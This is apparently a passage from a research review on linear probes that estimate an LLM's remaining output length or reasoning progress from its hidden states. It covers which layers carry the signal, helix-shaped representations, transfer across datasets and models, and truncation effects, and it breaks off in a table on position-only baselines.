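| TriviaQA | 10,000 / 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.77 | not run |

Every value is below 1. The median over the 14 natural-language pairs is 0.73, a 27% reduction in error. The consistency across three model families is stronger evidence than any single value, because a quirk of one model's training or one dataset's format couldn't produce it.

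Still, part of the improvement over a constant could come from position alone.

The study repeats most probes with three random seeds, and for Llama the standard deviation across seeds is usually below one token. This understates the uncertainty because all seeds use the same stored answers, so the deviation reflects only the randomness of probe training. The probe's error varies more between separate experiments within the study. For Llama on GSM8K, it is 34.5, 36.6 or 38.8 tokens. Differences of a few hundredths between entries in the table therefore mean little.

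### Why counting is easy

On Countdown, Llama's probe is off by 4.4 tokens on average, compared with 117.8 for the constant guess. If each number takes two tokens, one for the digits and one for the space after it, a countdown from 300 has about 602 tokens. With one text for each starting number from 0 to 300, the best constant guess would then be off by about 117.5 tokens, very close to the reported 117.8. So each number probably does take two tokens, which makes the probe's error about two numbers.

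In a countdown, the current number indicates the remaining length. If the model has just written 150, then 150 numbers are left, or about 300 tokens, whatever the starting number was. The probe only needs a linear encoding of the current number, which it can multiply by two. This number is a local cue, so the probe doesn't need a forecast.

Counting up is harder because the current number isn't enough to determine how many remain. At 150, a model counting to 160 has 10 numbers left, and one counting to 300 has 150 left. The hidden state must contain both the current number and the target from the prompt, and the probe must subtract the current number from the target. A weighted sum can do this, but the error is larger. For Olmo, the ratio of 0.29 corresponds to about 34 tokens, or roughly 17 numbers.

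In both counting datasets, the training and test sets each contain one completion for every number from 0 to 300, so every test prompt also appears in training. If the model counts correctly, the two completions are identical. The results therefore can't show that the probe works for numbers it hasn't seen. Memorisation is probably not the main reason for the near-perfect scores on Countdown, though, because Count has the same overlap but much higher errors.

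### The best and worst results on natural language

Among the natural-language pairs of model and dataset, the probe does best with Llama on GSM8K. Its error is 36.6 tokens on answers that average about 230 tokens, almost 50% lower than the constant guess's error of 70.2. Unlike on Countdown, no single word in a worked solution shows how many tokens are left.

Olmo on OpenThoughts is at the other end, with 196 tokens against 219, an improvement of only 11%. A countdown from an end-of-prompt estimate does about as well. One likely cause is a lack of training data. The probe has very many weights, but OpenThoughts supplies at most 800 training texts, and fewer once unfinished answers are removed. Training runs for up to 4,000 steps with eight texts per step, or 40 passes over 800 texts, compared with only about four over the GSM8K training set. With that much repetition, a probe can learn details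 of individual texts that don't recur elsewhere.

Two other results in the study fit this explanation. In a separate set of runs, the same kind of probe had an error of 178 tokens on Olmo's OpenThoughts answers, so the error varies noticeably between runs. In those runs, a probe trained on up to 10,000 MMLU-Pro answers had a slightly lower error on OpenThoughts (174.5 tokens) than the probe trained on OpenThoughts itself. Olmo's hidden states therefore probably contain more linear information about these answers than the ratio of 0.89 suggests.

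### What an error of 37 tokens means

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second. A GSM8K answer of 230 tokens then takes 4.6 seconds, and a typical error of 37 tokens is about 0.7 seconds. Halfway through, with 115 tokens left, an error of that size would give an estimate of 78 or 152 tokens, or a wait of 1.6 or 3.0 seconds when the true wait is 2.3. That would be accurate enough for a rough progress display, but few people need one for an answer that takes less than five seconds.

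Individual estimates can also be much worse than the average. Merzouk and colleagues show part of a Qwen3-4B answer that they picked from those with the highest errors. Over six consecutive tokens, the estimates range from 6 to 71 tokens remaining, when the actual number is more than 800.

Estimates near the end of an answer are probably more accurate than average. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the error of their nonlinear predictors fell as the end approached. Some of the drop in absolute error is automatic, because there is less room for large errors when few tokens remain. A 10-token error also matters more near the end. It is trivial with 200 tokens left, but with 10 left it could mean predicting that the answer is already over.

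A progress estimate would be most useful for long outputs, but the study limited answers to 1,024 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes about 20 seconds, while a reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens takes more than five minutes. The error of 37 tokens on short mathematics solutions can't simply be scaled up to predict the error on such long traces.

A server can schedule requests using less precise estimates. Yan and colleagues point out that distinguishing a 50-token request from a 500-token one may matter more than correcting an estimate of 53 tokens to 50. If two GSM8K answers have 40 and 200 tokens left, estimates that are each off by 37 tokens still put them in the right order. With 100 and 130 tokens left, the same errors could reverse the order, but running the longer answer first would add little delay.

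## Which layers carry the signal, and what shape does it take?

The main probe of Merzouk and colleagues combines all layers, so it doesn't show which ones carry the information. When single layers are compared, the middle ones mostly do best, though often by small margins. The shape of the signal is less certain. A linear probe can succeed even if the model encodes progress along a curve, and the one study that describes such a curve used methods that tend to produce wave patterns from any smooth sequence.

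### Probing one layer at a time

Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate probe for remaining length on each layer of Qwen3-4B, using its GSM8K answers. The error is high in the early layers and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third, with most of the drop in the middle third. The combined probe, which uses all 36 layers and the token embeddings, is more accurate than every single-layer probe. This could be because different layers hold different information about length, but the combined probe also has 37 times as many weights as a single-layer probe and can average out noise that differs between layers.

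The sweep begins with layer 0, the token's starting vector. In Qwen3 this vector depends only on the token itself, not on its position or the tokens before it, so a probe at layer 0 can do no better than a table that lists a typical remaining length for each token. Its error is far higher than the combined probe's, so the current token alone can't explain the result. Later layers could still be adding only information about the position and the earlier tokens.

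Because the hidden state is a running sum, information that appears in the middle layers usually remains in the top layers. The error is flat across the upper third, as expected if the later layers did nothing further with the estimate.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared three depths in each of their models. The table gives the average error in bins for the completed fraction, where a constant guess has an error of 2.50:

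| Model | 29% depth | 57% depth | 86% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.33 |

The middle layer is best in all three models, but in the two smaller ones its lead over the next best is only 0.11 and 0.13 bins, or a little over one percentage point of the trace. If the three depths were equally good, the same one would still be best in all three models one time in nine. Qwen3-4B's lead of 0.22 bins is more convincing. The middle layer is also best on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, although for DeepScaleR-1.5B the margin is less than 0.02 bins. With only three depths tested, the true peak could be some distance from 57% depth.

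According to Merzouk and colleagues, Shahout and colleagues found layers 8 to 15 the most informative. Those layers are 25% to 47% of the way up the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, somewhat lower than the other two studies would suggest. But Shahout and colleagues used a nonlinear predictor, which may have been able to use information that a weighted sum could not yet extract. Eisenstadt and colleagues chose to use only the last layer, so their results don't help to locate the signal.

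The studies' results also differ for the last layers. Accuracy drops between 57% and 86% depth in the ten-bin probes, whereas the error for remaining length stays level. Accuracy may drop because the last layers mainly prepare the choice of the next token, which could obscure signals that change more slowly. But the two studies measured different quantities on very different texts, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

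None of these groups swept the layers of a model with more than eight billion parameters. Merzouk and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, but with all layers combined, and they caution that their sweep of Qwen3-4B doesn't show which layers matter in larger models.

### Counting the text written and forecasting the text to come

A length probe can draw on how much text has already been written or on a prediction of how much will follow, and the two are hard to tell apart in the middle of an answer. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated them by probing only the first and last generated tokens. LARFT is a method for training models to write the number of words a user asks for, partly by having them count the words in their own outputs. The researchers used the probes to see how this training affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model.

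The model answered 100 Chinese and English prompts with target lengths between 128 and 512 words. A ridge regression fitted at every layer predicted the actual length of each answer, and its score was the correlation between predicted and actual lengths on answers left out of the fit.

The correlation is already high at layer 2 for the last token, but for the first token it is negligible in the shallow layers and rises sharply around layer 10, about a third of the way up. The pattern is the same in the original model, a version trained only with a reward for hitting the target length, and the version trained with LARFT.

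Both probes predict the total length T, but from different information. At the first token, the elapsed position t is 1 in every answer, so the probe has to rely on what the model has taken from the prompt. At the last token, t equals T, so a count of the existing text is enough. In this model, then, the count can be read from very early layers, while information about the length to come appears in much deeper ones.

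Predicting the remaining length r = T − t requires both t and a forecast of T. A probe for r can't do well at a layer where only t is readable, which would explain why the error on Qwen3-4B drops mainly in the middle third of the layers. Predicting the completed fraction depends less on depth. At 29% depth, the ten-bin probes already achieve 81% to 90% of the best layer's improvement over a constant guess. Much of their accuracy may therefore come from the amount of text written so far, but this is only a hint, because 29% is not far below the depth at which the forecast appears in Qwen2.5-7B, and other models may differ.

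"Forecast" may also be too strong a word for what the first-token probe finds, because the prompts state a target length and the probe could be reading that number. If the model followed the instruction perfectly, nobody could distinguish a plan from a copy of the request. The same problem affects the finding that the LARFT-trained model has the highest correlation. When a model follows length instructions more closely, the lengths of its answers are easier to predict from the request, even if its hidden states encode length no better. A better test would compare answers to prompts with the same target, since the probe would then have to predict which answers run long.

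Each probe has thousands of weights but only about 80 training answers. The scores are also correlations, which don't measure bias, so predictions that were always twice the true length would score a perfect 1.

### How a model counts towards a limit

The studies of progress have not traced how a model might compute T − t. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a related task, continuing text wrapped at a fixed line width. To break the line correctly, the model has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It receives tokens rather than characters, and the prompt doesn't state the line width, so the model has to work out both the character count and the width.

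The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

Most of the counting happens in the first two layers. It is done by attention heads, which work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. In effect, each counting head multiplies a number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters per token, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads cover different distances from the break, and their outputs add up to the character count. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads across two layers explain 97%. This fits *LARFT*'s finding that the length of existing text is readable by layer 2.

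The model represents the count as a position along a curve, rather than as a single number that grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and counts further apart point in different directions. The curve takes a few more dimensions than a straight line, but it keeps the 150 values far enough apart to distinguish without needing extremely long vectors.

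A second curve of the same kind encodes the line width. It appears at the line-break tokens, each of which stores the length of the line it ends. The model uses attention to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break.

An attention head scores a pair of tokens with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A simplified version with circles shows why curves are useful here. Put the count i on a circle at angle iδ and the width k at angle kδ, where δ is a small fixed angle. The dot product of the two points is

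cos((k − i)δ),

which is largest when k = i, whatever the width is. If the head first rotates the count forward by ε steps, the product becomes

cos((k − i − ε)δ),

and now it peaks when exactly ε characters remain. If both numbers were on a straight line, the product would be i × k, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak at any particular difference.

Haiku has heads that do almost exactly this, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. One head isn't enough, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Several heads with different offsets together produce a distinct output for each number of characters remaining. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

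The researchers also showed that the model uses these curves. When they deleted the six-dimensional count from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count with the average vector for a different count, the model changed its prediction of the break to match. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, drew some attention heads away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction.

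*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up by T-Tech, applied the same line-wrapping set-up to open models. It found features whose activity rises and then falls along the line, as in Haiku. Larger models were not always better at the task.

The number of characters remaining is a limit minus a count, just like r = T − t, so the study shows that a language model can represent both quantities, subtract one from the other and act on the difference. The limit is much harder to obtain for the length of an answer, because the model would have to forecast T, whereas it can get the line width from earlier lines. The Count task of Merzouk and colleagues is closer to line wrapping, because the prompt contains the final number.

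Gurnee and colleagues first tried ordinary probes, with little success. They later concluded that they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. The completed fraction t/T is a similar mixture, so a probe could predict it moderately well from t and some hints about T, even if the model has no variable for progress.

### How a linear probe reads a curve

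A linear probe on Haiku's hidden states after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though those states trace a curve as the count increases. A linear probe works as long as the curve advances fairly steadily along one direction, however much it bends in others.

If points are evenly spaced along half a circle, the best weighted sum of their two coordinates explains 96/π⁴, or 98.6%, of the variance in their position along the arc. A linear probe therefore recovers position almost as well as it would from a straight line. Over a full circle, the share falls to 6/π², or 61%, because the start and end are the same point and the probe has to give both the same value. A helix avoids this problem if it also moves along its axis, since a probe can then read position from the axis alone.

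The form of the probe also matters. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fitted a separate weighted sum for each bin, so the weights for each bin can point towards a different part of a curve. Such a probe could read progress from a full circle with little trouble except near the point where the two ends meet, whereas the single weighted sum that Eisenstadt and colleagues used could not read it. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a separate sum for each count from 1 to 150, and the typical error after layer 1 was about five characters.

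A linear probe can perform well whether the signal follows a straight line, an arc or a helix, so researchers have to look at the hidden states themselves to determine the shape.

### The Progress Helix

Rufail and colleagues studied the shape of the signal for progress through a chain of reasoning, in a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. They recorded activations from Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen as the models worked on GSM8K problems and an artificial repeated-arithmetic task. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, followed by Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence down into waves. The strongest wave completes one cycle over the reasoning chain and grows larger from layer to layer. They call the resulting path the Progress Helix.

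A wave that completes one cycle per chain can dominate even if the representation doesn't rotate as the model reasons. Fourier analysis splits a sequence into waves that complete 1, 2, 3 or more whole cycles over its length, and any slow change from start to finish shows up mostly in the one-cycle wave, which is the slowest. If a model encoded p along a straight line, the wave with k cycles would account for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for one cycle and 15% for two. The one-cycle wave would dominate in short and long chains alike.

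PCA has a similar tendency, which appears even in a random walk through a high-dimensional space. Each step goes in a random direction and contains no information about when the walk will end. Yet over the course of the walk, the first principal component follows half a wave, cos(πp), the second follows a full wave, and the third follows one and a half. They account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Because the first component rises or falls steadily throughout, a linear probe fitted to that one walk would explain 98.6% of the variance in p. The same probe would not predict p on a new walk, because the new walk drifts in other directions.

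Gurnee and colleagues derive a related result for points on a circle. If the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are exactly Fourier waves. They also show in a simulation that rippled curves form whenever many ordered values have to fit into a few dimensions, and researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and years. Hidden states probably change smoothly over a text because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so we should expect waves and helix-like curves whether or not the model tracks progress.

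This doesn't undermine the probes, which predict progress on problems outside their training data. A random walk could not produce that result, so hidden states must change partly in the same direction from one trace to the next. The shape of that change remains in doubt, because a steady drift, an arch and a true helix can all produce a strong one-cycle wave.

Cutting the traces in half would help show whether a model's hidden states really turn once per reasoning chain or whether PCA and Fourier analysis create the pattern. If the turn is real, the hidden states should complete only half of it in the first half of a trace, measured along the directions found from whole traces. If the analysis creates the pattern, running it again on the first half alone would produce another full cycle.

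On DeepScaleR-1.5B, the ten-bin probes' predictions are most certain near the beginning and end of a trace. If the hidden states followed a closed circle, the first and last bins would be next to each other, and a probe would often mistake one for the other. This is some evidence that the model's hidden states don't follow a closed circle, though they could still follow a helix, which also moves along its axis.

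The one-cycle wave may grow across layers simply because hidden states generally get larger with depth, which makes most components grow. Its share of the total variation at each layer would be more informative than its size. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, also found that longer generations automatically change measurements of the path that hidden states take, so comparisons are misleading unless researchers correct for length.

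### Three interventions on the helix

Rufail and colleagues also changed the activations during generation, and this changed what the models wrote. An artefact of PCA alone could not explain that effect, but the helix can still be interpreted in more than one way.

One experiment replaced the natural path with an artificial helix that turns at constant speed, and the models' reasoning collapsed. The paper concludes that the same dimensions also carry information about numbers. If so, the helix is not a separate progress variable, and adjusting it would disturb the calculation.

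In another experiment, removing the attention heads that contributed most to the one-cycle wave made the generated texts significantly longer. These heads may help the model detect that it is near the end. But the texts might also be longer because the removal disrupted the model's calculation, for example by making it repeat steps. Removing other heads that affect accuracy by a similar amount would show whether the extra length is specific to the helix.

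The third intervention moved the activations onto a helix that runs faster or slower by a factor γ. Changing γ controlled the length of the output. Accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85 rather than at the natural speed of 1, so moderate changes in speed apparently don't break the calculation, unlike the switch to constant speed. The changes in length could still come from the numbers stored in the same dimensions. Rescaling another smooth, high-variance path through the hidden states by the same factor would test this.

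## Does the readout carry over to other tasks, models and trace lengths?

Linear probes trained on one set of step-by-step answers often work on another, but probes trained on counting have failed on every natural-language dataset tried. On reasoning traces longer than any in the training data, the ten-bin probes lose accuracy, and for one model they do worse than a constant guess. Researchers have found a signal in every model they tried, though they fitted a new probe for each model.

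### Moving a probe to another dataset

Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe for remaining length on one dataset and applied it, with its weights unchanged, to the same model's answers on another. The probe passes if its average error is lower than that of the best constant guess for the new dataset. The test is demanding because the constant is calculated from the test answers themselves, while the probe was trained without information about their typical length.

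The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry is the probe's error divided by the constant guess's, so values below 1 are passes.

| Trained on | Count | Countdown | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Countdown | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
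| OpenThoughts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The OpenThoughts probe is off by 133 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the constant guess and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro. It gets about three quarters of the improvement that training on MMLU-Pro gives. On GSM8K it is off by 108 tokens, much worse than the constant guess's 70. The Count probe does worse than the constant guess on MMLU-Pro, with an error of 229 tokens against 172.

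Across all three models, probes trained on natural language passed 29 of 44 tests, and probes trained on counting passed 2 of 28. Both passes came from probes trained on Count and tested on Countdown. The 72 tests involve only 15 combinations of model and training set, so they are far from independent, but natural-language probes did better within each model.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a pass. For example, a probe whose predictions on GSM8K are always exactly 100 tokens too high would fail because its error of 100 is above 70. Yet it would track the fall in remaining length perfectly, and subtracting 100 would correct it.

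### Why counting doesn't transfer

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that how well a probe transfers to other tasks depends on the variety of its training data. In a counting task, one number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer. A probe trained on counting can therefore succeed by using any direction in the hidden states that correlates with that number, even if that direction is unrelated to length in other tasks. Natural-language prompts vary much more, so a probe trained on them has to use a direction that works across many kinds of text, and that direction should also work for counting.

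The errors on Count support the first half of this explanation well. On Countdown, a probe can estimate the remaining length by doubling the current number. On Count, the same rule would give estimates that rise as the remaining length falls, with an average error of about 200 tokens. The Countdown probes are off by 184 tokens on Count for Llama and 169 for Olmo, compared with about 117 for a constant guess, so they probably depend mostly on the current number.

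The second half of the claim has weaker support. On the counting tasks, natural-language probes passed only 10 of 18 tests, and none beat the constant guess by more than 15%, compared with 70% for Llama's own Count probe. If a general length direction exists, it works poorly on counting tasks.

The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern. Llama's OpenThoughts probe was trained on only 500 finished answers and passed three of its four transfer tests, as many as the MMLU-Pro probe, which was trained on more than 9,000. This would fit the variety explanation if OpenThoughts problems are more diverse, but nobody measured their diversity.

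Typical answer length probably matters too. In Olmo's results, which cover more datasets, remaining lengths vary least on GSM8K and TriviaQA among the natural-language datasets, and probes trained on either of these pass on the other. Probes trained on MMLU-Pro or OpenThoughts pass on each other's datasets and on MATH, beating the constant guess by 19% to 27%, but both fail on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, the MMLU-Pro probe fails and the OpenThoughts probe ties with the constant guess (150.7 tokens against 151.0). A probe trained on long answers will tend to overestimate short ones, and on a dataset of short answers even a moderate overestimate is enough to make it less accurate than the constant guess.

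The system prompt also differs between datasets. It describes a maths tutor for GSM8K and MATH, and a general assistant for the other three natural-language datasets. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures on GSM8K, since the same Olmo probes pass on MATH despite a similar change of prompt.

A simple experiment could test whether the direction transfers even when the length scale does not. Researchers would keep the transferred weights, refit only an overall multiplier and a constant on a few dozen answers from the new dataset, and test again. If OpenThoughts probes then worked on GSM8K, that would show that their direction was already right.

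### Ranking texts by length

Rank correlation avoids the problem of scale. It is 1 when a predictor orders texts correctly by length and about 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one, and adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it. Two studies of server scheduling report rank correlations for linear readouts of total length at the end of the prompt. Neither tests whether a probe used in the middle of an answer transfers.

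Yan and colleagues trained a readout for Qwen3-8B on LMSYS, a collection of mostly everyday chatbot conversations, and applied it to requests from other datasets. It still ranked Alpaca instructions and MATH problems well by length, but its rank correlation was only 0.498 on non-English requests from the Aya dataset. They then updated the readout's weights after every eight completed requests, using a formula that fits the new lengths while keeping the weights close to their previous values. This raised the correlation to 0.820, with each request ranked before its own length was used in an update.

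A shift or rescaling can't change the order of the predictions, so this gain must have come from a different direction in the hidden states. Qwen3-8B's states still contained linear information about length in the other languages, but the weights learned from LMSYS missed much of it, so a failed transfer is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

*MOSAIC* (2026), a system that distributes questions among several language models, fits a ridge regression to each model's hidden states and compares three sets of multiple-choice questions. Applying a readout trained on one set to another lowers the rank correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.25. A single readout trained on all three sets does about as well on each as a specialised one, so one direction can work for several tasks if the training data include them. Merzouk and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, and a probe trained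 on all the natural-language sets might transfer better than theirs.

### Traces longer than the training data

To test longer traces, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept every trace above 16,000 tokens out of training. The table compares their best probes, from the middle layer, on shorter and longer traces. Errors are measured in bins, and a constant guess has an error of 2.50.

| Model | Right bin, up to 16,000 | Right bin, above 16,000 | Error, up to 16,000 | Error, above 16,000 |
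|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.09 | 2.02 |

On long traces, DeepScaleR-1.5B's probe is less accurate on average than always guessing the middle of the trace. All six of the model's probes have errors above 2.8, so the failure doesn't depend on the layer or on whether the probe is also given the question. Qwen3-4B's probe loses most of its advantage but still beats a constant guess by about a fifth. Qwen3-0.6B's probe hardly gets worse, though the evaluation questions produced only 42 long traces for this model, compared with 133 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 640 for Qwen3-4B.

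A probe could fail like this by relying on a typical length. If it treats token 8,000 as the end of every trace, its estimate on a 20,000-token trace reaches 100% when only 40% of the tokens have been generated. Its average error on that trace is 30 percentage points, or about three bins. DeepScaleR-1.5B's error is almost exactly this size. This doesn't prove that reliance on a typical length causes the error, since long traces may also contain different text, such as repeated attempts at the same problem.

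Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also ran the probes on benchmark problems, using traces that their fine-tuned models had written. On the long traces, the probes for DeepScaleR-1.5B again did worse than a constant guess, with errors of 32 to 42 percentage points against about 25. But the middle-layer probe for Qwen3-4B was off by only 13.7 points. Dividing position by the mean trace length gave an error of 36.7 points, but that method is bound to fail on traces selected for being unusually long. The probe's improvement over a constant guess is more impressive, but it is based on only 40 traces and the best of several probes. The same model's error of about 20 points on the larger set is more reliable.

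These results are compatible with those of Eisenstadt and colleagues, who grouped their test traces by length and found a consistently low error in every group. Their traces were far shorter (the largest token budget was 2,048), and the test traces came from the same datasets as the training traces. Their result shows that the error stays level within a familiar range of lengths. The tests above 16,000 tokens measure the error outside that range, where a probe can easily fail even if it does well within it.

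Their progress predictors also transferred from MATH-500 to GSM8K with only a small rise in error, although GSM8K was the hardest target for the remaining-length probes. This may be because the progress predictors estimate the completed fraction, which runs from 0 to 1 in every dataset, so they don't have to adjust to shorter answers. The two datasets are also similar, since both consist of mathematics problems and the models received the same instruction for both.

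There is much less evidence on changed prompts. Eisenstadt and colleagues gave a model one counting problem, about three-digit numbers with no repeated digits, under four instructions ranging from thinking slowly and explaining in detail to thinking quickly and answering concisely. The estimates rose with actual progress each time. These four traces of one problem show that a new instruction doesn't always break the readout, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

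### The answers that never finished

All of these numbers depend on which texts the researchers kept. The share of answers that Merzouk and colleagues discarded for reaching the 1,024-token limit varies enormously by dataset. For Llama it was:

| Dataset | Training answers discarded | Test answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Count and Countdown | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.8% | 14.0% |
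| MATH | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 37.5% | 31.0% |

The filter removes the longest answers, which changes the relation between position and remaining length. Every answer it keeps that is still running at token 900 has at most 124 tokens left, but in real use an answer at that point can have more. Of Llama's 200 OpenThoughts test answers, 62 hit the limit. If 20 of the other 138 were still running at token 900, the test would cover only 20 of the 82 answers in progress at that point, and the 62 excluded answers would all have more text to come than any in the test. A probe trained only on the answers the filter keeps would tend to predict that such long answers were nearly done.

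The effect on the comparison with a constant guess is harder to predict, because removing long answers reduces the spread of remaining lengths and so lowers both the constant's error and the probe's. Removing them may also help transfer, because the shared limit makes answers to MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts more similar in length.

Eisenstadt and colleagues likewise used only generations that ended successfully. Such a filter can remove many traces. In their later experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model finished only 245 of 420 MATH-500 problems within a limit of 2,048 tokens.

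Yan and colleagues made the opposite choice and counted any output that reached 2,048 tokens as 2,048 tokens long. That length is correct for a server that stops there, but the model would have written more without the limit, so a probe trained on these labels learns about the limit as well as the model.

A third option is to keep unfinished answers and treat their length as "at least 1,024". For these answers, training would penalise the probe only when it predicted an ending before the limit. Statisticians treat survival times the same way for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Raising the limit is simpler but takes more computation, and some generations may never stop. Until someone tries one of these options, published results can't show whether a probe would detect that an answer will exceed the limit.

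### A new probe for each model

Most of the studies use small models, but Merzouk and colleagues also tested one larger model, Qwen3-32B, on GSM8K. The probe was off by 32.8 tokens, while the constant guess was off by 85.8. The ratio of the two errors is 0.38, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models might therefore encode length more clearly, but this is only one check.

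They warn against that conclusion. The two models come from different families and have different training, and each probe was scored on its own model's answers. Qwen3-32B's answers may simply be more regular. The larger model's hidden states also give the probe more entries to combine, and the result comes from a single run. At the end of the prompt, the two models have nearly equal ratios (0.71 and 0.72), so any advantage appears only during generation.

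Yan and colleagues provide a better comparison, within one model family, for predictions of total length made at the end of the prompt. They fitted a separate readout to each of six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. On ShareGPT conversations, rank correlation rises steadily with size, from 0.84 to 0.92, but the average error is lowest for the smallest model, at 151 tokens. It rises to 206 for the next model and then falls to 155 for the largest. Each model wrote its own answers here too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

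All these results come from fitting a new probe to each model, so they show only that each model has some direction that predicts length. None of the progress studies tests whether a probe fitted to one model works on another. The weights would be meaningless in another model, because entry 500 of a Llama hidden state has no particular relation to entry 500 of a Mistral one. Researchers would first have to learn a mapping between the two models' hidden states, using text unrelated to length. It would be easier to start with a model and its fine-tuned version, since their hidden states probably remain similar.

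In the closest existing experiment, *MOSAIC* fits a readout from one model's hidden states at the end of a prompt to the lengths of another model's answers. The rank correlations, between 0.59 and 0.77, are about as high as with each model's own hidden states. Much of the information in those hidden states is therefore about the question, such as how long an answer it needs, and isn't specific to the model that will write the answer. But each pair of models needs a new readout, so the experiment doesn't show that different models encode length in the same way.

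### Code, agents, open-ended writing and frontier models

There is little evidence outside mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues report results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but these come from models trained to write percentages rather than from probes.

For open-ended writing, the nearest results come from chatbot conversations. Yan and colleagues compared a countdown from the end of the prompt with a version of their predictor that reads new hidden states during generation. The second version's average error was 8% lower on ShareGPT and 7% lower on LMSYS, but the two versions also had different training labels, which could account for some of the difference. Both datasets mix many kinds of request, and there are no separate figures for stories or essays, which could reasonably end at many different points. Eisenstadt and colleagues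 list creative and other open-ended reasoning as unexplored.

No published study appears to report a linear readout of progress or remaining length for code. Existing linear probes on coding tasks predict other things. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probes Qwen3-4B at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's code will pass the tests. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probes for properties of the program an agent is editing, and transfers its probes between benchmarks.

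The same gap exists for agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies linear probes to an agent's hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, but the probes predict whether the run will succeed, not how much of it is left. A closer parallel comes from robotics. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) fits linear probes to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. These probes predict the share of time remaining in a physical task, 1 − t/T, where t/T is the completed fraction.

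Remaining length is also hard to define for an agent. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that later requests don't exist until earlier actions and tool calls have finished, and that each new request makes the model read the accumulated context again. If an agent makes five more calls, each with a context of 20,000 tokens, they consume 100,000 input tokens even if the model writes only a few words each time. A perfect estimate of how much is left in the current response would be little help in predicting how many tokens the whole run will use.

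Ouyang and colleagues adapted TRAIL, Shahout and colleagues' nonlinear hidden-state predictor, to agents working on the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3.8-27B, whose hidden states they could read, TRAIL's error was on average 14% lower than the error of a guess based on the median of past runs. Their own method, which uses no hidden states, had an error 35% lower than the same guess.

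Their study includes frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders can use these only through an interface that doesn't expose hidden states, so for these models the researchers had to run TRAIL on the hidden states of a substitute. The largest models with a published linear readout of progress or remaining length have about 32 billion parameters. Only the companies that build frontier models can test whether such a readout works on theirs.

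## Is the probe reading more than position and familiar words?

On short mathematics answers, the probe probably predicts remaining length more accurately than it could from the number of tokens written so far alone. It is unknown how much of this advantage comes from familiar words. On long reasoning traces, the evidence that the probe reads anything beyond position is weaker. The most striking result is that the estimate rises sharply when the model writes "Wait", but a probe that simply responded to that word would show much the same rise.

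### What position alone can achieve

Suppose half of all traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 4,000. Without any hidden states, the token number alone gives these estimates of the completed fraction p:

| Token | p in a short trace | p in a long trace | Best guess | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 6.25% | 3.75 |
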